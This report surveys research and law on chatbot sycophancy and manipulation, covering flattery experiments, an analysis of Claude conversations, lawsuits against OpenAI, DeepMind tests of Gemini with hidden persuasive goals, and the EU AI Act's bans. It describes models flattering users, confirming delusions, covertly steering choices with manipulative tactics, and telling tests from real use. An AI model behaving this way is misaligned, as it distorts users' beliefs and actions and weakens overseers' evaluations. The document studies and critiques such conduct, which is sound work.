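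They then ran two experiments with about 800 people each. In one, participants imagined themselves in a Reddit writer's place and read a single reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got a supportive assistant with those who got a critical one.

| Outcome | Someone else's conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
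| Belief that they were right (1–7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (1–7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Wish to use the assistant again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

A one-point shift on a seven-point scale is large after one short chat, and it concerned events that participants had lived through. Participants described the supportive and critical assistants as objective or fair at about the same rate. The wording may be one reason. When a user asked about deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model called the actions "unconventional" and credited the user with a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

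In the second experiment, however, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore show how a chatbot that sides with the user compares with one that condemns them, but not how either compares with a balanced adviser or with no advice. Nobody knows, either, whether the participants really were in the wrong. Given how harsh the critical chatbot was, a 13% greater wish to return to the flattering one seems rather small, but an A/B test would still pick up a difference like that, and a company might act on it.

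The Decoder reports that, in the *Science* version of the study, flattery's effects didn't weaken when the assistant sounded more like a machine or when people were told that an AI had written the reply. Labeling replies as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from flattery. Changing the model looks more promising. The Stanford team found that it could reduce sycophancy by modifying models, and that even making a reply begin with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

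### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often such things happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the team had data that outsiders can't get.

They defined three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone, which roughly match the three questions about agency. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The assistant distorts her beliefs if it leads her to think the forest is degraded scrubland. It distorts her value judgements if it pressures her into ranking the economy above nature when she doesn't really see things that way. It distorts her actions if it drafts a public comment that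 doesn't express her view and she submits it.

Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations, from none to severe. Failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild potential for distorting beliefs, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. Opus also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

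The most common severe problem, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. That is 0.00076 × 1,000,000, or 760 cases per million.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential, per million | Signs of actual distortion, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 760 | 480 |
| Value judgements | Between 100 and 760 | None found |
| Actions | Between 100 and 760 | 180 |

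The last column also draws on conversations with moderate potential. The rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in the first category.

The problems were most common in conversations on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Claude endorsed what users already suspected much more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. In some cases it answered "CONFIRMED" to elaborate stories of persecution. In other conversations it judged users' partners after hearing only one side, or wrote out complete romantic messages for users who kept returning for more.

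Four conditions went with higher rates:

- treating Claude as an authority;
- emotional attachment to it;
- dependence on it in daily life;
- vulnerability, such as a crisis or isolation.

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Authority and attachment correlated most strongly with signs that distortion had occurred. These correlations don't show whether attached users are easier to mislead or just bring Claude more decisions on which it can mislead them.

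### What users thought at the time

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs of actual harm. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, while those whose actions or value judgements had been distorted gave much lower ones. This is probably because signs of distorted actions or judgements often include regret, whereas people who adopt a false belief usually think it is true. A company that trains on thumbs ratings would therefore get some warning about messages people regret sending, but its training would reward responses that lead users to false beliefs.

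But companies don't train only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which is software that predicts which replies people will favour and scores them for training. This one was designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the replies that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. That is better than user ratings alone would suggest, but a developer who wants fewer such replies would have to train for that directly.

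### What a transcript can't show

The figure of 760 per million is less precise than it looks. Opus came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. Severe conversations are also so rare that if Opus wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for 500 of the 760.

Other errors lower the count. The screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so they missed anyone who followed bad advice and never came back to complain. They detected no distortion of value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, since people may take years to notice that a judgement wasn't their own.

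The ratings also have limits, because only some users leave them and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. These users may also have had good reasons for deferring to Claude. Patients are often right to defer to doctors, even though doing so creates the same potential for harm.

### The states sue OpenAI

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked for penalties of up to $10,000 per violation under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, PPC Land (2026) reports.

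Eight more states sued on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that Arizona accuses ChatGPT of encouraging teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discouraging them from telling their parents. The states also say OpenAI misled the public about its safety testing. No court has yet tried these allegations.

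OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate it. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until they were fixed.

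Both the states and OpenAI can cite the GPT-4o episode. The states can point out that OpenAI added a training signal that can favour agreeable replies and released the model despite its own testers' doubts. OpenAI can answer that it never intended the flattery and withdrew the update within days. Section 230 looks like a weaker defence here than it was for Meta, because it covers what other people post, and OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies. The states' harder task will probably be connecting agreeableness to particular injuries, as Kaley's lawyers had to do with Instagram's design.

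### Measuring sycophancy now

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The companies have since replaced these models, so the results are a poor guide to the assistants that people use in December 2026.

Among Claude conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from about June 2025. Possible causes include newer models, a change in who leaves ratings, and users' growing willingness to confide in a chatbot.

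A better test could describe the same quarrel to the model twice, once from each side. Yang cites earlier research in which models affirmed whichever side the user presented. If an assistant tells both people they did nothing wrong, it is being sycophantic to at least one of them in most quarrels, and testers don't need a panel of Reddit users to judge who was at fault. Testers could also ask the same question as a steady user and as a dependent one, and publish the result for the worst-served group alongside the average. That would expose the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found, provided the test included the right cues.

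Bengio and colleagues warn that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so a good score before release needs checking against how the model behaves afterwards. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating scales and prompts. OpenAI and Google could apply these to their own users' conversations and report how many thumbs-up the conversations that score worst received.

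## Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation by a language model

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied what happens when someone gives a language model a hidden goal and has it pursue that goal with real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 paid participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

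### Two chatbots and a set of cards

Each experiment covered one topic in one country, and participants began by placing their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as a reform of India's farm subsidies. In the finance ones, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health ones, they chose between two supplements, one stronger but riskier than the other.

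The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- The "manipulative prompt" gave the chatbot a hidden goal, which was to win the person over to one side, and told it to use particular manipulative techniques.
- The "goal-only prompt" gave it the same kind of hidden goal but told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.
- The comparison group used no AI and turned over six cards, which also favoured one side.

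Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then rated the subject again and received two offers.

| Subject | Offer that cost nothing | Offer that seemed to cost money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition anonymously | Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake an extra bonus on the chosen portfolio |
| Health | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus to try the supplement |

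The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants believed that their bonuses were at stake.

### What the ratios compare

The results are odds ratios. One of them covers participants who initially preferred the fund that the chatbot or cards would argue against. After talking to the chatbot with the manipulative prompt, 327 of them moved most of their money to the other fund and 175 did not, so the odds of switching were 1.87 to 1. Among those who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.543 to 1. Dividing 1.87 by 0.543 gives an odds ratio of 3.44. As shares, 65% of the chatbot group and 35% of the card group switched, so the chatbot group was slightly less than twice as likely to switch, not 3.44 times as likely.

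The table compares the manipulative prompt with the cards. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| Subject | View flipped | View strengthened | Accepted the free offer | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
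| Health | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

A person's view counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale to the side that the chatbot or cards favoured. It counted as strengthened if the person started out neutral or already on that side, and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale.

The cards were one-sided too, so none of these ratios compares manipulation with no influence. The ratios also can't separate the effect of manipulation from the ordinary effect of talking something through, because nobody in the experiments talked to a chatbot that argued its case openly or simply tried to help. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have changed people's views as well as manipulative ones.

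### Why finance and health differed

The chatbot's advantage over the cards was largest in finance and smallest in health, but much of that difference came from the cards. The finance cards strengthened views about funds for only 17% of the people whose views could have become stronger, while the health cards strengthened views about supplements for 58%. With the manipulative prompt, the chatbot did so for 49% in finance and 59% in health. The finance cards gave analysts' opinions, whereas the health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements, which participants may have found more convincing.

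Participants also rated the manipulatively prompted chatbot as less knowledgeable in health than in finance, with average scores of 3.3 and 4.2 out of 5. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health topics kept it close to the information in its instructions and made it dull to talk to. With the goal-only prompt, the chatbot strengthened 50% of views, compared with 58% for the cards.

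The low ratios in health are therefore weak evidence that people are hard to manipulate about their health. The ratios could have been higher if the model had had looser safeguards or the comparison cards had been duller.

### A changed mind, a signature and a dollar

In public policy, the chatbot's lead over the cards shrank as the commitment grew. Among people who started on the opposing side, 49% switched sides after the manipulative prompt and 31% after the cards. Among all participants, 40% signed the petition compared with 34%, and 15% donated compared with 12%, a difference that could be due to chance. People give up nothing by moving a slider, and some may do it out of politeness or because they think the researchers want them to. They give up little more by signing anonymously. Donating part of a bonus is better evidence of a real change, though the sums were small.

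Finance didn't follow this pattern. The chatbot had no clear effect on how many people asked for an adviser, but 62% of its users staked their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. People who have become confident in a portfolio may see less need for advice. Talking to a professional is also a sensible precaution, so more requests for advice would hardly count as harm.

Staking the bonus was also a reasonable choice. In the American and British versions, the stake could double, stay the same or halve, so a dollar would return about $1.17 on average if those outcomes were equally likely. The result shows that the conversation made people more willing to act, but not that it left them worse off.

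Comparisons between countries also gave different results for beliefs and actions. Indian participants strengthened their views less often than British or American participants in policy and health, but committed money more often. These comparisons pool the chatbot and card groups, so they may reflect general differences in how people in each country respond, and they don't show that manipulation works better in one country than another.

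### Does more manipulation persuade more people?

The researchers also had a second language model label the chatbot's replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, blaming outsiders, false promises and false urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of replies under the manipulative prompt and in 8.8% under the goal-only prompt. The lower figure may matter more for ordinary products, because it suggests that merely giving a chatbot something to promote can lead to some manipulation.

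On policy, the manipulative prompt produced more than three times as many manipulative replies as the goal-only prompt, but little extra persuasion. The odds ratio for flipped views was 2.10 with the manipulative prompt and 1.83 with the goal-only prompt, and the two prompts didn't differ clearly on any of the four outcomes. The result was different on health, where 55% of opponents flipped under the manipulative prompt and 41% under the goal-only prompt, but the researchers had no count of manipulative techniques for that topic.

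Some techniques may have backfired. People tended to shift less towards the chatbot's goal when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked outsiders or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't establish causation, since the chatbot may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. But they fit De Freitas and colleagues' finding that guilt was a poor way to keep people chatting.

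The counts are rough because the labelling model was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% on a set full of borderline cases.

### Assistants with hidden aims

Comparing a chatbot that has a hidden aim with an honest one would be more informative. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 233 people and GPT-4o. Participants read scenarios about someone else's problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or coping with criticism at work. They rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The harmful trackers included one that might not exist, one over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

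Participants talked to one of three assistants. The first tried to help. The second had a secret scoring system that rewarded it for steering people towards a particular harmful option, and the third had both the scoring system and a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people shifted to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and in 13% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistants. It was much lower with the helpful one, though the paper gives the figure as 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results.

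The list of tactics made no significant difference to the number of harmful shifts. It may have made the manipulation easier to spot, since 29% of people in the financial scenarios mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% when the assistant had only the hidden aim. That difference is uncertain because each group had only about 40 people. The hidden aim also mattered more than instructions about technique in DeepMind's policy experiments.

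In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) used more everyday requests for advice. They had 1,035 people discuss questions such as "Should I start investing?" with GPT-4o and measured the participants' beliefs before and after. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting risky investments, while others had a benign hidden aim or none. The resulting dataset is called PUPPET.

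When the chatbot had a harmful aim, the odds that a person shifted towards the harmful belief roughly doubled. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points on a 100-point scale, but this average doesn't measure the effect of manipulation, because it counts movement in either direction and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim.

The study's main contribution is about automatic detection. Shen and colleagues ran existing manipulation tests on the transcripts and compared nine scores with how far each person's belief had moved. Eight of the scores had no reliable connection with the change in belief. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

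Language models that predicted people's new beliefs from the conversation did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But even the most accurate model was off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for a forecast that nobody would change their mind. A company that wants to know how its chatbot affects people's beliefs therefore still has to test it on people.

### A bookshop with sponsored titles

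The most obvious reason to give an assistant a hidden aim is to sell something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored". The last column shows how accurately readers could name the promoted books afterwards. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

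| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first in search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by the chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuaded readers | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Readers chose sponsored books only slightly more often with a chatbot that listed those books first, without trying to persuade them, than with the search page. When the chatbot tried to persuade them, most readers chose a sponsored book.

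The warning and labels helped little, if at all. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and the published margins of error are consistent with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a very slight rise. The researchers also recruited the labelled group a few weeks later, which makes the comparison less reliable. Even a 12-point drop would have left the chatbot far more effective than a simple list.

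The way the models persuaded readers may explain why. They wrote glowing descriptions of sponsored books, and either added caveats to the other books or described them in a few flat sentences. Readers were more likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot made the alternatives less appealing this way. A "Sponsored" label warns readers to be careful about one book but doesn't explain why the others sound dull.

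It is less clear that the readers lost out. When the researchers offered them $1 in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion created real interest. They may be right, but most people in every group preferred the dollar, so the result may mostly reflect how little they cared which book they got. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group and by 1 point in the search group.

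### Showing users the tactics

Fuller disclosure has had better results. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, adapted from the one in the PUPPET study. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and explained which hidden aim it might serve.

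Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim in the ordinary window but 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, adjusted for topic, was 7.9 to 16.3 points.

DISARM probably did better than the bookshop's labels partly because it told people the chatbot's goal and which sentence was meant to influence them. But the experiments differ in other ways. For example, DISARM's users had a reason to resist a harmful idea, whereas a reader might enjoy a sponsored book as much as any other. The DISARM experiment also can't show whether its explanations helped or whether a blunt warning would have been enough.

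DISARM also relied on the chatbot's own plans. The chatbot wrote down its tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed it. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, a language model hardly agreed with human raters, who agreed only moderately with each other. An independent browser extension, which would see only the text, therefore couldn't yet identify tactics reliably. A company could show users its own model's plans, but one that profits from a hidden aim is unlikely to do so. The plans might also be misleading, since Williams and colleagues found that their model's written reasoning presented harmful advice as good for the user.

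Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the results don't show whether DISARM made people more discerning or just more suspicious. Showing another group the same tags on honest advice could have helped distinguish the two. The difference matters because a tool that raises false alarms might lead someone to reject sound medical advice.

### Paid participants, single sessions and small sums

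All five studies used volunteers in an artificial setting, which could have made the effects look larger or smaller than they would be elsewhere. Someone taking part for money may go along with a chatbot because that seems to be the task. DeepMind's participants could not leave the browser window to check a claim, and the bookshop's readers were told not to look up the books. Real customers can check claims and look up products, although many won't.

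None of the studies followed up with participants weeks later. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, so the effects of a short chat can last. But that study tried to correct false beliefs, and the effects of manipulation may not last as long. One session also doesn't show what happens when people use the same assistant every day. They might come to trust it more, or learn to recognize its patterns.

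The stakes in the experiments were low because it would be unethical for researchers to trick people out of their savings. People with more to lose would probably check more carefully, but companies would also have more to gain by persuading them. The experiments are good evidence that current prompting methods can make a chatbot an effective persuader, but we can't infer much from them about how much money or autonomy people are losing to such chatbots now.

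Simulated users don't behave enough like people to replace human participants, although using them would avoid the ethical problem. When DeepMind replaced its participants with language models, the share of replies under the manipulative prompt that used manipulative techniques rose from 30.3% to 64.5%. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which tests shopping agents on synthetic customers, also acknowledges that such users are not reliable stand-ins for people.

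A shop that already uses a sponsored assistant could produce better evidence. It could randomly give some customers an assistant with no sponsors, then compare what the two groups paid, how many items they returned and whether they were still satisfied a month later.

### From a test to a release decision

Google DeepMind (2026) says these evaluations are the foundation of how it tests its models for harmful manipulation. It uses the tests in its Frontier Safety Framework, which is based on "critical capability levels". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for manipulation in September 2025. Two months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation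 among four areas of severe risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

An earlier version of the framework calls for Google DeepMind to run "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold, to check whether a model is approaching a critical level. If a model reaches a threshold, the company prepares safeguards and writes a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. A company governance body must approve the safety case before general release, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

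The published experiments don't provide an obvious threshold. The odds ratio of 3.44 depends partly on how weak the finance cards were, and better cards would have lowered it without making Gemini safer. Using the same cards for every new model would at least show whether each one was more persuasive than the last. Google DeepMind would also need to decide which outcome to use, since a model can change many opinions and barely affect donations.

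Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks of this kind in 2025, and that most such efforts remain voluntary, although the EU's AI Act now places some legal duties on developers.

A threshold for severe harm will also miss most everyday manipulation. Steering people to a sponsored book does each reader little harm, even if a shop does it to millions. Developers could test for such manipulation separately by instructing a model to promote products covertly and checking whether it refuses. The five models in the bookshop experiment each came from a different company, and all steered readers about equally well.

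## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI

Developers mostly test for manipulation voluntarily, but the European Union has made some manipulative AI illegal. Article 5 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bars companies and public bodies from selling or using AI systems for a short list of practices. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. Both bans took effect on 2 February 2025. They carry the Act's highest fines but are narrower than they sound, because each applies only to systems that meet all of its conditions.

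### Four conditions in each ban

The table draws on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the law but don't bind the courts.

| Condition | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Someone puts it on the market, into service or to use | The same |
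| What the system does | Deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Material distortion of behaviour | The system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and they decide as they otherwise wouldn't have | The system materially distorts behaviour; the text doesn't mention informed decisions |
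| Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | To the person, someone else or a group | To the person or someone else |

The technique must also plausibly lead to the distorted behaviour, and the behaviour to the harm. If a chatbot flatters a customer who then loses money on shares it never mentioned, neither ban applies.

Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require that a practice impair people's ability to make an informed decision because, in the Commission's view, children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make one. An authority therefore doesn't have to show that a ten-year-old would have chosen sensibly if the app had disclosed how it worked.

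The Act recognises fewer vulnerabilities than the everyday meaning of the word covers. Temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but the Commission excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it. A companion chatbot that exploits a lonely man of 40 could break the law only under Article 5(1)(a), where the authority must also show that the chatbot impaired his ability to decide.

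### Where intent matters

Both bans apply to systems with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so a company can break the law without meaning to. The phrase "purposefully manipulative" in Article 5(1)(a) seems to require intent, but the European Commission's guidelines apply "purposefully" to the technique rather than the company. A technique qualifies if it objectively aims to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, even if the system learned it in training and nobody asked for it. The guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on how this can happen.

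One of the Commission's examples is a wellbeing chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water, and its provider has not taken proper precautions, the ban applies whatever the provider intended. The Commission is more lenient if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent serious harm. It is also more lenient towards a chatbot that sometimes gets facts wrong, provided that the provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

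Authorities normally ask how a technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches, a test borrowed from consumer law. That test would have missed the model trained by Williams and colleagues, which gave harmful advice mainly to the exploitable 2% of users. The Commission says that authorities may instead consider the effect on particular individuals when manipulation is closely tailored.

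This is a sensible reading, but it stretches the meaning of "purposefully". Under the same guidelines, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. A company could cite that advice against the Commission, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

### Lawful persuasion

For the European Commission, persuasion means giving people relevant and accurate information, being open about what the system is for, and leaving them able to judge for themselves. Neither advertising nor personalising it is manipulative in itself. Consent can also make a difference, so a language-learning app, for example, may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree.

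The Commission contrasts this with a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The midnight message about the boots works in much the same way. The Commission's account of manipulation is closest to Susser and colleagues', since the Commission says manipulation is covert in most cases. But the Act's preamble also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it wouldn't exclude Klenk's marketing expert just because she saw through the baby adverts.

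Openness and accuracy distinguish persuasion from manipulation better than the Commission's claim that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, partly because an inspector can check them. An honest salesman who talks a customer into a mediocre car has persuaded him without manipulating him, even though their interests differ.

### What makes harm significant

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The European Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and suggests weighing:

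- how severe the harm is, and how it combines with other harms;
- how many people it affects, and how intensely;
- how vulnerable those people are;
- how long it lasts and whether it can be undone.

Bruises and temporary discomfort will usually not count as significant harm. Short-lived effects may count if they happen often, and the Commission notes that psychological harm can build up before anyone notices it. Small harms to the same person can therefore add up to a significant one.

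It is more doubtful that small harms to many people can add up to a significant one. The number of people affected is relevant, and the Commission wants authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects. But it says that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". The most natural reading is that a serious harm is worse when it affects more people, but trivial losses don't become a significant harm even if a million people suffer them. The threshold is lower for children, for whom a risk that adults could accept may be unacceptable.

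### A loan, an advertisement and a feed

Three invented systems show how the conditions work in practice.

| Condition | Assistant that presses a debtor to borrow | Shop with honest personalised adverts | Feed that takes ten minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technique or vulnerability | Yes, it exploits debt | No | Arguable |
| Material distortion | Yes, if the pressure made the difference | No | Arguable |
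| Significant harm | Yes | No | Unlikely for most adults |
| Result | Banned | Allowed | Probably allowed, with exceptions |

A woman who already owes €9,000 asks a lender's chatbot how to pay a €400 electricity bill. The chatbot, which has access to her record of missed payments, tells her that an offer ends tonight and persuades her to borrow €3,000 at 60% a year, although the electricity company would have let her pay in instalments at no charge. After a year of paying only the interest, she has spent €1,800 and still owes the €3,000.

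This case fits Article 5(1)(b) well. Heavy debt can be a specific economic situation, the chatbot used it against her, and a loss of €1,800 is serious for someone in her position. The European Commission gives a similar example, in which an algorithm targets adverts for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty. If the offer didn't end that night, the chatbot may have broken Article 5(1)(a) as well.

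The lender's best defence is that desperate people take expensive loans anyway. An authority could test this by comparing similar customers who saw the same terms on a plain page. If far fewer of them borrowed, the chatbot's pressure caused the extra borrowing. If just as many did, the loan may still be a terrible product, but these bans don't cover it. A lender may use information about a customer's debt to protect her, for instance by offering her a smaller loan.

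The chatbot's maker may be at fault as well as the lender. The Commission expects makers of general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse of this kind and to prohibit it in their terms of use.

The shop uses past purchases to show hiking boots to hikers. Its prices and stock figures are true, and customers can see why they got an advert and switch off the personalisation. The shop meets the first condition in the table, because it uses an AI system, but none of the others.

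Suppose the shop adds the midnight message. On the Commission's account, it is now manipulating its customers, but it probably still does not breach the ban, because buying one unwanted pair of boots is not a significant harm. It could breach the ban if the software identified a compulsive shopper and led her to empty her bank account over a year. The AI Act does not protect ordinary customers from the timed message, so they have to rely on consumer law, which does not require significant harm.

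The feed is harder to judge. It uses autoplay and learns which videos stop people from leaving. The Commission counts dark patterns as manipulative techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm, and it lists altering users' sense of time as a subliminal technique. Some users would also have stopped earlier without autoplay, which might amount to material distortion. A user who loses ten minutes a day loses about 61 hours a year, but lost time isn't itself one of the harms on the Commission's list. The ban would probably not apply even if ten million users lost that much time, about 608 million hours a year in total. An authority would have to show that the lost time harmed someone's sleep, health or income.

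That average may hide a small group of users who lose far more time. If 99% of users lose 9 minutes a day and the other 1% lose 109, the average is still 10 minutes. Losing nearly two hours a night could seriously damage someone's sleep, and the ban requires significant harm to only one person. A company whose own data showed such a group would find it hard to call the harm unforeseeable. The case is stronger if the group consists of children, since one of the Commission's examples of a banned system is a game that uses unpredictable rewards to keep children playing compulsively.

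### The missing definition of "subliminal"

The Act doesn't define "subliminal techniques" either. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) compares two possible meanings. In the narrow sense, which is common in psychology, a technique is subliminal if it influences people through a stimulus they don't notice, such as a word flashed too quickly to read. In one study, drivers received information about their energy use through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. They drove more economically, even those who said they hadn't felt anything.

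Banning only such stimuli would achieve little. According to research that Bermúdez and colleagues cite, the effects tend to fade within a tenth of a second, and the stimuli seem to trigger only actions that people already intended. A signal may also be noticeable to one person but not to another, or to the same person when rested but not when tired.

They propose a broader definition, on which a technique is subliminal if it aims to influence people who are likely to remain unaware of at least one of three things:

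- that someone is trying to influence them;
- how the influence works;
- what it does to their decisions, values or beliefs.

This matters for adverts matched to personality. In a Facebook experiment, software judged whether people were extroverts or introverts. Extroverts saw a make-up advert telling them to dance as if nobody were watching, while introverts saw one that said "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Matched adverts led to 50% more purchases than unmatched ones, though other researchers have questioned the study's methods. The readers knew they were looking at adverts, but not that the wording depended on a guess about their personality. The honest shop would therefore be using a subliminal technique if it did the same without telling customers.

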